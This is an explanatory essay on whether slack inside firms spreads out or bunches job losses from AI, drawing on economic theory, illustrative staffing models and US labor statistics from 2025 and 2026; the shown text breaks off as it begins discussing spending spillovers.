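# Does slack inside firms delay job losses from AI or bring them all at once?

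## What slack is and why firms carry it

Organizational slack consists of the resources, including staff time, that a firm holds beyond what its current output requires. An office with ten clerks and work for nine has slack, and so does a company that keeps an unneeded department open because closing it would be unpleasant. Economists have written about slack since at least the 1930s and still disagree about how common it is, why owners tolerate it and whether it counts as waste.

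Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of the work of clerks, programmers, analysts and managers, so a firm that uses it needs fewer people. The firm may still employ as many as before for years, and the difference between the number it employs and the number it needs is slack. Some people expect slack to protect jobs, since firms that already tolerate idle time can tolerate more of it. Others expect firms to put off dismissals until a cheaper rival, a recession or a new owner forces them to make the cuts all at once. Skeptics argue that many of the "AI layoffs" of recent years removed people who had too little to do before AI arrived.

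### Slack, X-inefficiency and labor hoarding

The standard concept of slack comes from Richard Cyert and James March, who described a firm as a coalition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Members, such as a sales chief or a head of engineering, each contribute something and have a minimum they will accept to stay. Slack is the revenue left over once the firm has paid everyone that minimum. Caves and Krepps (1993) explain in *Fat*, a study of white-collar job cuts in American manufacturing, that members can take this surplus as money or as "policy payoffs", and that some of it can also appear as unusually high profit. A policy payoff might be a larger staff, a favorite project or a gentler pace of work. Suzuki, a management scholar, thinks that Cyert and March's formula, the resources available less the "payments required to maintain the coalition", may be the most neutral definition.

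Slack defined as a sum of money is awkward for counting jobs. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, a paper on how firms share out investment funds, defines slack as the resources a firm allocates to a task minus the least that would accomplish it, which is easier to apply to people. By analogy, surplus staff are the number of people a firm employs minus the number its current output requires at normal effort. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff and work for 900. It has 100 surplus staff, but there might be no idle people, because all 1,000 could be working at nine-tenths of the normal pace. In a 40-hour week, each would then have four hours of on-the-job leisure, meaning paid time that goes neither into more output nor into other work.

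X-inefficiency is related to slack but measured differently, as the gap between what firms produce with their labor and equipment and what they could produce with them. Leibenstein (1966) named it in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*. Economists had usually worried about the losses that arise when monopoly or tariffs steer resources to the wrong uses, but these looked tiny. One well-known estimate put the gain from abolishing monopoly in the United States at no more than a thirteenth of 1 percent of national income. Leibenstein suspected that the losses inside firms were much larger.

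Leibenstein took his examples from other people's fieldwork. Two oil refineries in Egypt were less than half a mile apart, and for many years one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. The poorer refinery began to improve greatly when new managers took over, with the same workforce. At a steel plant in Horndal, Sweden, output per man-hour rose by 2 percent a year even though the owners made no new investment and kept maintenance to a minimum. Productivity advisers from the International Labour Organization (ILO) often cut firms' unit costs by more than 25 percent without new capital, by rearranging workshops, changing how materials were handled or tying pay to results. Leibenstein acknowledged that the cases were "spotty", that he could not show they were typical, and that other things had also changed in some of them.

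Labor hoarding, the third term, is defined by the firm's motive. A firm hoards labor when it keeps people through a period when it has little work for them because dismissing them and rehiring later would cost more than their idle wages. A manager who cares only about profit will do this in a short slump.

The three do not always occur together. A struggling firm may have no slack in Cyert and March's sense, because its revenue barely keeps its members from leaving, and still be badly X-inefficient because its work is poorly organized. A thriving firm may be very well organized and have no surplus staff, but still have slack that it pays out in high salaries. Hoarding workers makes sense only while the firm expects their work to come back. If AI permanently removes the need for them, a firm that still keeps them must have some other reason.

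### Why slack lasts

Firms do seem to miss profitable ways to cut costs. Leibenstein cites a British study in which 600 consulting assignments with measurable results raised productivity by 53 percent on average and returned about 200 percent on the consultants' fees, yet relatively few firms bought such advice. Caves and Krepps tease their fellow economists for the opposite view, which they call the "Law of Cash-Strewn Footpaths," that if a firm could cut its costs, somebody would already have profited by doing so.

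Firms carry slack partly because office output is hard to measure. To employ exactly the right number of white-collar staff, a manager would have to compare what the last person hired adds to revenue with what that person costs. Much office work is done in teams, so nobody can tell who contributed what. Even where a firm can count something, such as memoranda, it can't translate the count into revenue. Caves and Krepps searched the literature on personnel management for a solution and found a survey that concluded there was no broadly acceptable measure of white-collar productivity. They add that the problem is worst for central management and its support staff, whose contributions are the hardest to separate.

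When nobody can measure how many people a firm needs, managers' preferences can push the number up. Oliver Williamson, an economist of organizations, argued in the 1960s that executives like having staff, who make their jobs easier and more pleasant, and like making big decisions, which take more people to prepare and carry out. William Niskanen made a similar case about government bureaus and extended it to any department funded by headquarters rather than by its own sales. People in such a department know far better than headquarters how few of them could do the work, but they gain when the department grows, so they have no reason to tell.

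Slack could not last long if rivals took business from the firms that carry it. "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", wrote the British economist John Hicks in 1935. Leibenstein's view was much the same: where competition is light, many people will accept a less efficient firm in return for less pressure and better relations with colleagues. Adversity can make them look for improvements. Leibenstein quotes a company president whose sales came within 1 percent of forecast while spending missed it by 30 percent, mostly because of manufacturing problems. Only then did the firm try new production methods and bring in engineers to advise, though it could have done both earlier. Decker's *Why do firms choose to be inefficient* extends the argument to firms run by their owners. These owners keep every extra dollar, but a comfortable owner values the next dollar less than one close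 to bankruptcy does, and so has less reason to look for it or to risk an untried method.

Leibenstein turned the point about rivals into a small model. The higher the industry's average unit cost in the previous period, the higher each firm lets its own cost be. Suppose, with invented numbers and a straight line where Leibenstein drew a curve, that this period's average cost is 40 plus 0.6 times last period's. An industry with an average cost of 100 will then stay at 100 indefinitely, even if every firm in it could produce for 70, because all the firms are equally slack and none feels pressure to cut costs. If better methods become known and the 40 drops to 30, average cost falls to 90, then 84, 80 and 78, and gradually approaches 75. The cuts get smaller each period, and some firms go out of business along the way.

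The decline is gradual because each firm reacts only to what its rivals have already done, and because Leibenstein assumed many firms, none large enough to change the average by itself. A newcomer with very low costs and the capacity to take half the market would violate that assumption.

### The objection that the waste is not waste

In 1976 George Stigler, a leading defender of standard price theory, urged economists to drop the concept of X-inefficiency. His opponent Leibenstein, in *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), summarized him as claiming that the supposed inefficiency is really ignorance and error, and that firms do minimize their costs, even when they pick different techniques in similar circumstances. The commentary in Peped's *What is X efficiency?* (2016) is kinder to Stigler. In its account, he argues that much of the spread in costs between firms can be explained by differences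 in information and by the difficulty of writing contracts that make managers and workers act in the owners' interest, and that economists should look at these before they blame anything as vague as waste.

The objection implies that the 100 people at the imaginary firm may not be surplus. They may cover for sick colleagues, train newcomers and know how to deal with awkward customers. Sidney Winter, whom Caves and Krepps cite, suggested that administrative staff build up "unconventional assets" that outsiders cannot observe and current production does not require, but that the firm's long-run value depends on. The hours spent building these assets look like slack.

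Alchian and Kessel (1962) made another version of the objection before Stigler's article appeared. In *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, they argued that people in business pursue comfort, status and pleasant company as well as money, and that it is rational to take income in these forms. Their examples include lavish offices, shorter hours and secretaries who sit idle so as to be available immediately. They called a firm inefficient only if it could have more money with no loss of comfort, or more comfort with no loss of money. On their account, firms differ in how much money comfort costs the people who run them. If a regulator caps a utility's rate of return, those people gain nothing from profit above the cap, so a relaxed office costs them nothing. In an unregulated competitive firm, the owners would pay for the same office.

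Leibenstein replied to Stigler that X-inefficiency comes from labor contracts that leave much unsaid, from people's discretion over their own effort, and from behavior that does not maximize anything, rather than from missing information or mistakes. His best evidence was already in the 1966 article. When ILO advisers went back to firms in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found that some managers had returned to the old, less productive methods. Ignorance cannot explain this, because the managers had already used the better methods, but Alchian and Kessel's idea of chosen ease can. Managers who found the new methods tiresome and faced no penalty for dropping them would drop them.

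Most economists sided with Stigler, which Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, attributes to a "combination of brilliance and bluster", but Perelman thinks Leibenstein's reply was well reasoned and his challenge is still relevant. Empirical work continued, and Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, counts about 300 studies since 1967. These researchers estimate a frontier, the most that firms can produce from given inputs, and score each firm by its distance from that frontier. The average score is about 0.8, which means the typical firm could produce the same output with 20 percent fewer inputs.

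Frantz supports the theory, most of the studies he describes concern banks, and few of them tested why firms fell short. The shortfall in a score of 0.8 also combines idle time with anything useful that the researchers failed to measure. Changes in scores over time are harder to explain away. Spanish savings banks' scores rose from 0.44 in 1985 to 0.80 in 1995, while the government was loosening its rules. A permanent hidden cost would not explain that rise, though the old rules may themselves have forced some of the inefficiency on the banks.

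What would end the surplus matters more for jobs than what it is called. If managers do not know they are overstaffed, it ends when somebody checks. If people have chosen an easier life at work, it will last until that becomes expensive. If the 100 do valuable work that nobody measures, the firm needs more than 900 people, and cutting to 900 will damage it. The surplus in a real firm is probably a mixture of these, and even its managers cannot be sure of the proportions.

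### Slack from before AI and slack from AI

The imaginary firm's 100 surplus staff built up for the ordinary reasons, before it had any AI. Now suppose that AI lowers the number of people the firm needs by 5 percent a year while its output stays the same. Suppose also that the firm dismisses no one and replaces anyone who leaves.

| Year | Staff employed | Staff needed | Surplus staff | Of which due to AI |
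|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 855 | 145 | 45 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 812 | 188 | 88 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 772 | 228 | 128 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 733 | 267 | 167 |

The 5 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. Constant output is also a strong assumption. If need rises in step with sales, sales growth of about 5.3 percent a year would keep the number needed at 900, and AI would add no slack.

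In the first year AI frees less than two hours a week per person. Because that time is spread over 1,000 people, no single job is left without work, and an employee who finishes a document early can hand it in at the usual time. The measurement problem that hid the old slack also hides the new slack at first. By the fourth year more than a quarter of the payroll is surplus, which is much easier to notice.

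If the firm dismisses 100 people after the first year and mentions AI, an outsider can't tell how many were among the 45 whose work AI had taken over and how many among the 100 the firm didn't have enough work for anyway.

### What "protects jobs" and "all at once" can mean

The claim that slack protects jobs can mean that it makes losses fewer, later or smoother, or some combination of these. A firm that always matched its staff to its needs would start at 900 people and cut 45 jobs in the first year and slightly fewer each year after, down to 39 in the fourth, for a total of 167. The slack firm that keeps 1,000 people for four years and then cuts to 733 loses 267 jobs in one round, so it has delayed the losses without reducing or smoothing them. If it cuts only to 833, keeping its customary cushion of 100, it loses 167 jobs, as many as the first firm, but later and all at once.

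The number of job losses also depends on what counts as one. Displacement is the loss of a job because the work no longer needs a person. A firm that stops replacing people who quit or retire displaces nobody, but it offers fewer openings, which may leave someone who leaves school that year worse off.

"All at once" is just as loose, because it can describe one firm, one industry or the whole economy. If forty firms like the example each cut 267 jobs in a single round, the losses come all at once at every firm. But if ten of those firms cut each year for four years, the economy loses a steady 2,670 jobs a year. If one event forces all forty to cut in the same year, it loses 10,680 that year. If the forty belong to one industry that faces a cheaper rival, a town or an occupation can suffer badly while total employment hardly changes. For the whole economy to lose the jobs together, something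 such as a recession has to affect firms in many industries within a short time. One company's mass dismissal is therefore weak evidence of a wave of losses across the economy, and a smooth national employment figure can hide many abrupt cuts.

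## The case that slack delays and softens job losses

People who expect slack to protect jobs usually accept that AI will save labor. But they doubt that firms quickly turn saved hours into dismissals, and they think voluntary departures can account for most of the reduction in staff. If they are right, the example firm would never have to dismiss 267 people in one round.

### Saved hours and spare people

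In its first year, AI frees roughly two hours a week per employee at the example firm, which is too little to eliminate any one person's job. To cut one job, the firm would have to find about 22 people with similar work, divide one person's tasks among the other 21, and make sure that nothing important is lost when that person leaves. Planning this takes managers' time, and meanwhile employees use the hours to check work more carefully or do tasks that had been waiting for months. The hours may not even show up as free time. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a finding by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, that employees who use AI work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't, although busier people may be quicker to take up AI.

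This argument depends on AI saving many workers a little time each. An AI system that handles every routine invoice takes over enough work to fill entire jobs in the invoicing team, and the team's manager will notice.

### What it costs to let someone go

Managers who know they have surplus workers may still have reason to keep them. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle 2014) traces how economists worked out the reasons in the early 1960s, while studying why output per hour often fell in recessions. Most economists had expected it to rise, because firms would dismiss their weakest workers and the rest would work harder for fear of losing their jobs. Thor Hultgren of the National Bureau of Economic Research examined the records industry by industry and found that hours per unit of output fell in 83 of 90 expansions and rose in 70 of 99 contractions. Plants may run less efficiently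 below capacity, but firms also seemed to be keeping more people than they had work for.

In 1962, Arthur Okun listed reasons for firms to keep workers when business is slow. Dismissing and rehiring people costs money, some contracts require severance pay, and layoffs can damage morale. Experienced staff also have skills worth keeping, so a firm may prefer to "stockpile underemployed labor" rather than risk having only untrained people when business picks up.

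Walter Oi published a formal model in the same year. Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016) quotes a passage that describes the costs of taking people on as the firm's investment in its labor force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst earns $60,000 a year and that finding and training one costs $20,000, which the firm expects to recover over four years. Ignoring interest, the firm will hire only if the analyst's work is worth at least $65,000 a year. Once it has hired her, the $20,000 is already spent, so it will keep her as long as her work is worth more than $60,000. If AI lowers that value to $62,000, the firm will keep her but not replace her when she leaves, so hiring stops before layoffs begin.

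Oi's argument works even if the fall in value is permanent, which matters for AI. But in this example it protects the analyst only from a fall of up to about 8 percent. Beyond that, the firm would keep her only for Okun's reason, the hope that the work will return. An analyst with nothing to do costs $20,000 in wages every four months, as much as it would cost to replace her. On these numbers the firm might keep her for a few months while it finds out whether a new AI tool works well, but not for years. J. M. Clark, who discussed labor as an overhead cost in 1923, pointed out that a layoff costs society considerably more than it costs the employer, so employers who look after their own interests will still dismiss too many people.

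### Promises nobody wrote down

Firms also keep people because they have implicitly promised to. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, describe a company as a set of long-term understandings, many too complicated to write into a contract. A firm might pay people less than they are worth when they are young and more when they are old, which gives them a reason to stay, work hard and learn skills that no other employer would pay for. The firm would gain by dismissing them once they are old, but if employees expected that, they would not accept the bargain.

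Managers may keep such promises to protect the firm's reputation, since a firm known for breaking its word will struggle to strike the next bargain. Shleifer and Summers think this is only part of the explanation, because most people keep their word even when nobody will punish them for breaking it. They point out that most company pension plans of the usual type raised their payments after the inflation of the late 1970s, although no contract required it. In their view, owners deliberately appoint managers who will put such commitments ahead of profit, often people who have spent 20 or 30 years at the company and owe their rise to the colleagues around them. They argue that these managers would honor the promises even after a large and permanent fall in demand.

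The argument that slack delays and softens job losses depends on that claim, because AI may permanently reduce a firm's need for staff, and concern for its reputation would then do less to restrain layoffs. A company that expects to hire few people in the next decade has little to gain from being known as a good employer.

Keeping the promise can also become very expensive. Shleifer and Summers describe a firm, roughly typical of American companies in the 1980s, that spends $70 of every $100 of sales on wages and $20 on materials and keeps $10 as profit. If the example firm had the same proportions, its original 100 surplus staff would cost $7 per $100 of sales, and the 267 it would have after four years of keeping everyone would cost almost $19, nearly twice its profit. Loyal managers might accept that, but a buyer who never made the promises would see an easy way to raise profits by cutting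 the surplus jobs.

### New work for the people who stay

Slack looks less like a cost if the firm can find other work for its staff. People with a few free hours can learn a new system or try out a product that nobody had time for. 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects, and Google has said that its similar "20% rule" produced Gmail. Both examples come from MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, which adds that few if any companies have kept up such programs for as long as 3M, and that even Google's commitment has reportedly wavered.

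Two well-known successes are weak evidence about the average firm. The most cited test, *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996), covered 264 functional departments, such as marketing or finance, in two multinational corporations. Innovation followed an inverted U, peaking at a middling level of slack. Nohria and Gulati (1997) explain that with too little slack, nobody dares to try anything uncertain, while with too much, people become complacent and managers stop asking which projects are worth the money.

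This evidence comes from only two companies, and a department can innovate without creating work for its surplus clerks. The shape of the curve also weakens the hope that AI will pay for the retraining it makes necessary. A firm with 100 surplus staff may be near the peak, but one with 267 could be well past it.

New work would also have to arrive quickly. If AI cuts the staff needed for the same sales by 5 percent a year, the example firm's sales must grow 5.3 percent a year to keep 900 people busy. If the cut is 15 percent a year, sales must grow 17.6 percent a year, which few established firms manage for long.

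### Why the savings may come slowly

Much therefore depends on how fast AI reduces the need for people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this will happen slowly, because reorganizing work around a technology takes longer than inventing it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines and retrained their workers. Similarly, an insurer that buys a capable AI system still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, rewrite its procedures and persuade its regulator.

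On this view, AI can reduce jobs only as fast as organizations change how they work. The argument is strongest where AI helps a person with part of a job. It is weaker where an AI system can take over the whole job, because there is less to reorganize. It is also weaker for new companies that build their procedures around AI from the start, because they have no old ones to rewrite.

### Letting people leave

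Suppose that 8 percent of the example firm's staff quit or retire each year, and that the firm stops replacing them the day it adopts AI. The table compares the number of staff who remain with the number the firm needs, if AI reduces that need by 5 percent a year and if it reduces it by 15 percent. Output stays constant in both cases.

| Year | Staff remaining | Needed at 5% a year | Surplus | Needed at 15% a year | Surplus |
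|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 1 | 920 | 855 | 65 | 765 | 155 |
| 2 | 846 | 812 | 34 | 650 | 196 |
| 3 | 779 | 772 | 7 | 553 | 226 |
| 4 | 716 | 733 | 17 short | 470 | 246 |

With savings of 5 percent a year, the firm never needs to lay anyone off. By the fourth year, attrition has absorbed both the new surplus and the original 100 surplus people, and the firm has to hire 17. With savings of 15 percent a year, attrition cannot keep up, and after four years 246 people have too little to do, about a third of those who remain. Attrition can absorb the whole surplus within four years only if savings are no more than about 5.5 percent a year. Over a longer period, savings must stay below the 8 percent of employees who leave each year. Slack protects existing employees only while AI's gains are slow relative to the rate at which they leave.

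Real quit rates look more favorable than 8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted* shows that 1.3 percent of staff quit each month in 2025 in finance and insurance and in the information industries, or more than 15 percent a year. If 15 percent left every year, the example firm would be down to 522 people by the fourth year, only 52 more than it needed under the faster AI scenario.

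But these rates probably overstate how quickly attrition can shrink a firm. They include people who leave within months of being hired, and a firm that has stopped hiring soon has no recent hires to lose. People also leave jobs that the firm still needs to fill. It may lose its best engineers while its invoice clerks stay, and then it must either retrain the clerks or hire engineers.

People are also less likely to quit when other firms aren't hiring. In October 2025 the monthly quits rate for the whole US economy fell to 1.8 percent, the lowest since May 2020, according to the job site ZipRecruiter's *October Job Openings Rise, Hinting at a Labor Market Rebound*. Separations in the category that includes retirements were 8.9 percent lower than a year before. If the example firm's leaving rate dropped from 8 percent to 6, it would have 781 people after four years, 48 more than it needed,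 even with slow AI. A single firm can shrink without layoffs by waiting for its staff to find better jobs, but if most firms do this at once, there are fewer better jobs to find and attrition slows.

### The people who are never hired

The main weakness of the case is that attrition moves the loss to somebody else. If the example firm had stayed at 1,000 people and replaced everyone who left, it would have hired 320 people over the four years. On the slow-AI path it hires 17. Nobody loses a job, but the firm never offers 303 openings that would mostly have gone to people outside it, including those looking for a first job.

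Defenders of slack can fairly answer that cutting hiring harms each person less than layoffs do. A 50-year-old laid off after twenty years loses the value of skills that only that employer wanted, as well as the higher pay that Shleifer and Summers describe as the reward for earlier years. A graduate the firm never hires can apply elsewhere. This argument is strong when one firm or industry is shrinking but weak when openings are scarce everywhere. According to Wilkins, early-career technology workers already have a higher unemployment rate than their industry as a whole.

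Surplus staff can delay the hiring of outsiders after a slump too. The columnist Walter Lippmann, whom Biddle quotes, observed in 1936 that American employers had kept more men than they needed through the bad years. Early in the recovery, employers therefore gave more work to those men, and the unemployed had to wait until the men already employed were fully busy again.

### The American labor market in 2025 and 2026

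After the pandemic, US employers struggled to fill vacancies, and when growth slowed, some seem to have kept workers for fear of not being able to replace them later. The San Francisco Fed's *From Hiring Difficulties to Labor Hoarding?* (2023) found evidence consistent with this in the relationship between output and unemployment, and concluded that firms had adjusted partly by changing hours instead of the number of employees.

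Late in 2025 some economists said that labor hoarding was over, and there were figures to support them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) counted 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in October, a category that includes firings for cause and the end of seasonal jobs. The 2025 total was 21.2 million, 1.2 million more than in 2024, according to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Hires fell by 1.5 million and quits by 1.3 million.

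The increase did not become a wave of layoffs. Layoffs and discharges were down to 1.6 million in January 2026, and in October 2026 employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of their staff, close to the lowest rate on record (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Hiring was also low, at 3.4 percent of employment that month, and quits were at 2.1 percent. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. In Marketplace's *Is the low-hire, low-fire labor market showing signs of change?* (2026), the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards describes it as "basically standing still". Employment rose by 165,000 jobs in October and fell by 6,000 in November.

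Oi's model predicts few hires and few layoffs when the value of labor falls slightly, but this pattern could have a cause other than AI. ZipRecruiter blamed slow hiring in 2025 partly on uncertainty about tariffs. According to Wilkins, Goldman Sachs counts about 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, which is about 1 percent of all layoffs and discharges in 2025 alone. Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) cites the bank economist Bill Adams, who attributes part of the calm to an aging workforce and lower immigration, which reduce the number of new jobs the country needs to stay fully employed. Workers may therefore be keeping their jobs for reasons unrelated to slack.

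The national figures give little sign that firms in general are shrinking by attrition. American employers hired 63.0 million people in 2025 and lost or dismissed 62.8 million, so overall they replaced everyone who left. Some industries may still be shrinking this way. Employment in insurance, which involves a great deal of routine paperwork, had fallen for 13 months in a row by November 2026, according to an economist whom Carbonaro quotes. A long, steady decline while layoffs are rare across the economy would fit attrition, although the employment total doesn't show how many people left and how many the insurers dismissed. Job openings in finance and insurance together also rose by 162,000 in October, so at least some employers in the sector want more people.

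Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects the low-hire, low-fire market to last one more year and thinks the layoffs are only delayed. Skeptics in the same article say bosses keep people around for reasons that have little to do with output. In the 1960s, Williamson made a similar point about executives and their staffs.

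## The case that slack builds up job losses that then come at once

The labor economist Gad Levanon expects a recession to trigger the layoffs that Goldman Sachs says are still to come. In *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Labor Matters, he argues that technology makes cuts possible gradually, but managers make many of them at once. While revenue is growing, managers have good reason to keep surplus staff, for much the same reasons that Okun gave in 1962, and no one wants to be the first to announce mass cuts in a growing economy. A recession gives managers an excuse to move to the smaller staff they already had in mind. As evidence, Levanon notes that most of the roughly 7 million manufacturing jobs the United States lost between 1979 and 2010 disappeared during or soon after recessions, although the labor-saving technology was available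 throughout.

Levanon thinks much of the surplus staff stays on the payroll until managers have an occasion to cut it, whereas people who expect a soft landing think it shrinks as employees quit and retire.

### The size at which a cut pays for itself

Suppose the example firm keeps replacing everyone who leaves, so its surplus grows from 100 workers to 145, 188, 228 and 267 over four years. Each surplus worker costs $100,000 a year, and severance costs $50,000 a person. Because the spare time is scattered across the whole staff, the managers have to regroup tasks, rewrite procedures and retrain those who stay in order to cut jobs, and the firm loses some business meanwhile. Suppose all this costs $30 million however many people leave, and the managers approve a reorganization only if it pays for itself within two years.

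Over two years, dismissing one person saves $200,000 and costs $50,000 in severance, a net gain of $150,000. Dismissing S people therefore pays for the reorganization when

150,000 × S ≥ 30,000,000, or S ≥ 200.

In year two the firm has 188 surplus staff. Dismissing them would bring in $28.2 million, $1.8 million too little for the managers to act, so they keep them. In year three the gain would be $34.2 million, and 228 people lose their jobs at once, although AI reduced the number of staff the firm needed by only 40 that year.

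The firm now has 772 employees and work for all of them. Its surplus starts again from zero, grows by fewer than 40 people a year and doesn't reach 200 until year nine. Employees go through one year of mass dismissals and then five years without any, even though the technology improves at a steady rate. The fixed cost causes this pattern. Without it, each dismissal would pay for itself in six months, and the firm would let people go as soon as it had no work for them.

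A downturn lowers the threshold because part of the $30 million is business the firm loses while its managers are busy reorganizing, and it loses less when orders are few. If the fixed cost falls to $20 million, the threshold drops to about 133, which the firm passes in year one. In a slump that year, 145 people would lose their jobs two years before the firm would otherwise have made any cuts. Falling sales also raise the surplus directly. In year two, a drop of about 1.5 percent in sales would raise the surplus from 188 to 200, which is the threshold when reorganizing costs $30 million.

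If the firm relies on attrition and AI saves 5 percent a year, the surplus never reaches the threshold and the firm never makes a mass cut. If AI saves 15 percent a year, the surplus passes 200 in year three despite attrition, and 226 people lose their jobs at once. So whether the firm makes one large cut depends on how fast AI improves and on whether managers stop hiring when they first have people to spare.

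### Why a profitable firm would wait

It seems odd that the firm waits to cut its surplus staff. Even before it has any AI, removing the 100 surplus staff would cost $35 million, including severance, and save $10 million a year, a return of almost 29 percent. An owner who could borrow at 8 percent would do it immediately. The firm waits because of its two-year payback rule, and the size of surplus that triggers cuts depends heavily on that rule. Managers who allowed three years for payback would cut once the surplus reached 120 staff, while managers who insisted on one year would wait until it reached 600.

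Even managers who ignored the payback rule, morale and reputation and simply minimized costs would still cut jobs in batches. Suppose AI makes about 45 more people surplus each year. Reorganizing every year would cost the firm $30 million a year, plus about $2 million for the staff who become surplus in between. Reorganizing every four years would cost an average of $7.5 million a year, plus $9 million for surplus staff, about half as much in total. Costs are lowest if the firm reorganizes about every three years and eight months, dismissing some 164 people together rather than waiting until it has 267 surplus staff.

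Managers may also wait because they expect AI to improve. If they think next year's systems will take over more of the work, they would rather reorganize once, around those systems. Dunne, Haltiwanger and Troske (1996) make a similar point about factories in *Technology and Jobs*. If adopting a new technology has a fixed cost, a producer may ignore minor improvements until enough of them have accumulated.

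The argument would be much weaker if AI also made reorganizing cheaper, for instance by mapping who does what and drafting the new procedures. If the fixed cost were $5 million, the example firm's threshold would be 33 people. More people than that become surplus each year, so the firm would make a modest cut every year.

### Factories that changed in jumps

Real workplaces seem to change in jumps. Dunne and colleagues tracked the share of nonproduction workers, such as managers, clerks and engineers, at individual American factories through the 1970s and 1980s. This share was rising across manufacturing as a whole, but in any given year many factories hardly changed while an unusually large number changed a great deal.

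Most of the national change happened inside existing factories, and almost all of the long-run rise came while manufacturing employment was shrinking. Dunne and colleagues suggest that factories, like the example firm, can reorganize more cheaply in a slump. Retooling may mean stopping work or taking managers away from production, and both cost less when there is little to produce.

These figures measure the mix of workers, though, so a factory that dismissed a tenth of every group would show no change. The tails were also fat on both sides, and a simple story about labor-saving technology does not explain why some factories moved sharply toward production workers. Equipment, research spending and other signs of new technology accounted for a significant part of the long-run rise, but factors the researchers could not observe accounted for most of it and for most of the variation over the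 business cycle. The study is good evidence that factories change in jumps, but weaker evidence that technology is the cause.

### Long booms and postponed reorganization

The example firm delays cutting jobs because its surplus is still too small. A firm can also delay because business is good. Kathryn Koenders and Richard Rogerson modeled this in *Organizational dynamics over the business cycle* (in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Productivity, Labor, and the Business Cycle*, 2005) to explain jobless recoveries, in which output recovers after a recession but employment does not.

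In the model, a firm that grows large picks up waste, meaning duplicated or unnecessary work, and then needs a fixed number of workers beyond those its output requires. Each period, the manager can either run production or try to remove the waste. While the manager is reorganizing, each unit of output takes more labor because nobody is giving production full attention. The attempt may fail, but once it succeeds, the firm no longer needs the extra workers.

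Suppose a firm needs 900 workers for its output and employs 100 more because of waste, and that reorganizing raises the labor needed for a given output by 10 percent. In normal times, reorganizing ties up 90 workers for as long as it lasts. If sales are 20 percent higher, it ties up 108, and if they are 20 percent lower, 72. The benefit, 100 workers saved in each later period, is the same in each case. The firm therefore postpones reorganizing until demand falls below a certain level. The longer demand stays above that level, the more firms enter the next recession with waste.

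Koenders and Rogerson compared the eight American recoveries between 1954 and 2001. In five of them, employment began to recover no more than one quarter after output. After the recessions that ended in 1970, 1991 and 2001, the lag was three, six and seven quarters. All three recessions had followed unusually long expansions, as the model predicts.

Three slow recoveries out of eight are limited evidence, and Fernando Alvarez, commenting on the paper in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis volume, suggested repeating the exercise for other rich countries. The model also leaves out changes in wages. If pay rises in booms, surplus staff cost more while the firm is postponing the reorganization, which gives it a reason to reorganize sooner.

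A more awkward fact for the model is that employment grew slowly after 2001 because firms hired few people, while the model works mainly through dismissals. Koenders and Rogerson reply that a firm with surplus staff who know the business well, and whom it expects to need again, may keep them and let its workforce shrink as people leave. That soft landing is compatible with their model, so slow recoveries after long booms do not show that firms carry out postponed reorganizations through mass layoffs.

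Job losses also come gradually in their illustration, because each firm that tries to reorganize has a 5 percent chance of success per period and so takes 20 periods on average. They point out that if every attempt succeeded immediately, employment would fall steeply once and then grow. How suddenly AI job losses come will therefore depend partly on how quickly firms can reorganize once they decide to. A recession might lead thousands of firms to start reorganizing in the same year, but the dismissals could still take several more years.

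### When many firms cut together

Thresholds help explain why mass dismissals at separate firms sometimes coincide. Suppose 40 firms like the example firm have the same growing surplus but different costs of reorganizing, so their thresholds run from 105 to 300 surplus staff in steps of five. In year two, a slump that ends within the year lowers every firm's fixed cost, and therefore its threshold, by a third.

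| Year | Surplus at a firm that has not yet cut | Firms that cut, no slump | Jobs lost, no slump | Firms that cut, slump in year 2 | Jobs lost, slump in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 9 | 1,305 | 9 | 1,305 |
| 2 | 188 | 8 | 1,504 | 27 | 5,076 |
| 3 | 228 | 8 | 1,824 | 0 | 0 |

Without a slump, each firm cuts in one step, but total job losses rise gradually because only eight or nine firms reach their thresholds in any year. With the slump, 27 firms cut in the same year, and more than three times as many people lose their jobs that year. No firm cuts in year three, because the slump brought its cuts forward. AI improves at the same rate in both cases.

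A sudden improvement in AI could, like a recession, affect many industries at once, because firms in very different industries buy systems from the same few suppliers. If one release raised the surplus by 50 people at every firm in the table, the firms close to their thresholds would all cross them together. They would first have to learn to use the new system, though, and firms learn at different speeds.

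### Whether cuts can spread through lost spending

Layoffs might also set off more layoffs, because people who lose their jobs spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one version of this idea, in which several identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom are the firms' own workers. Each firm decides how much of its work to give to AI. It keeps everything it saves on wages, but all the firms share the loss when its former workers spend less.

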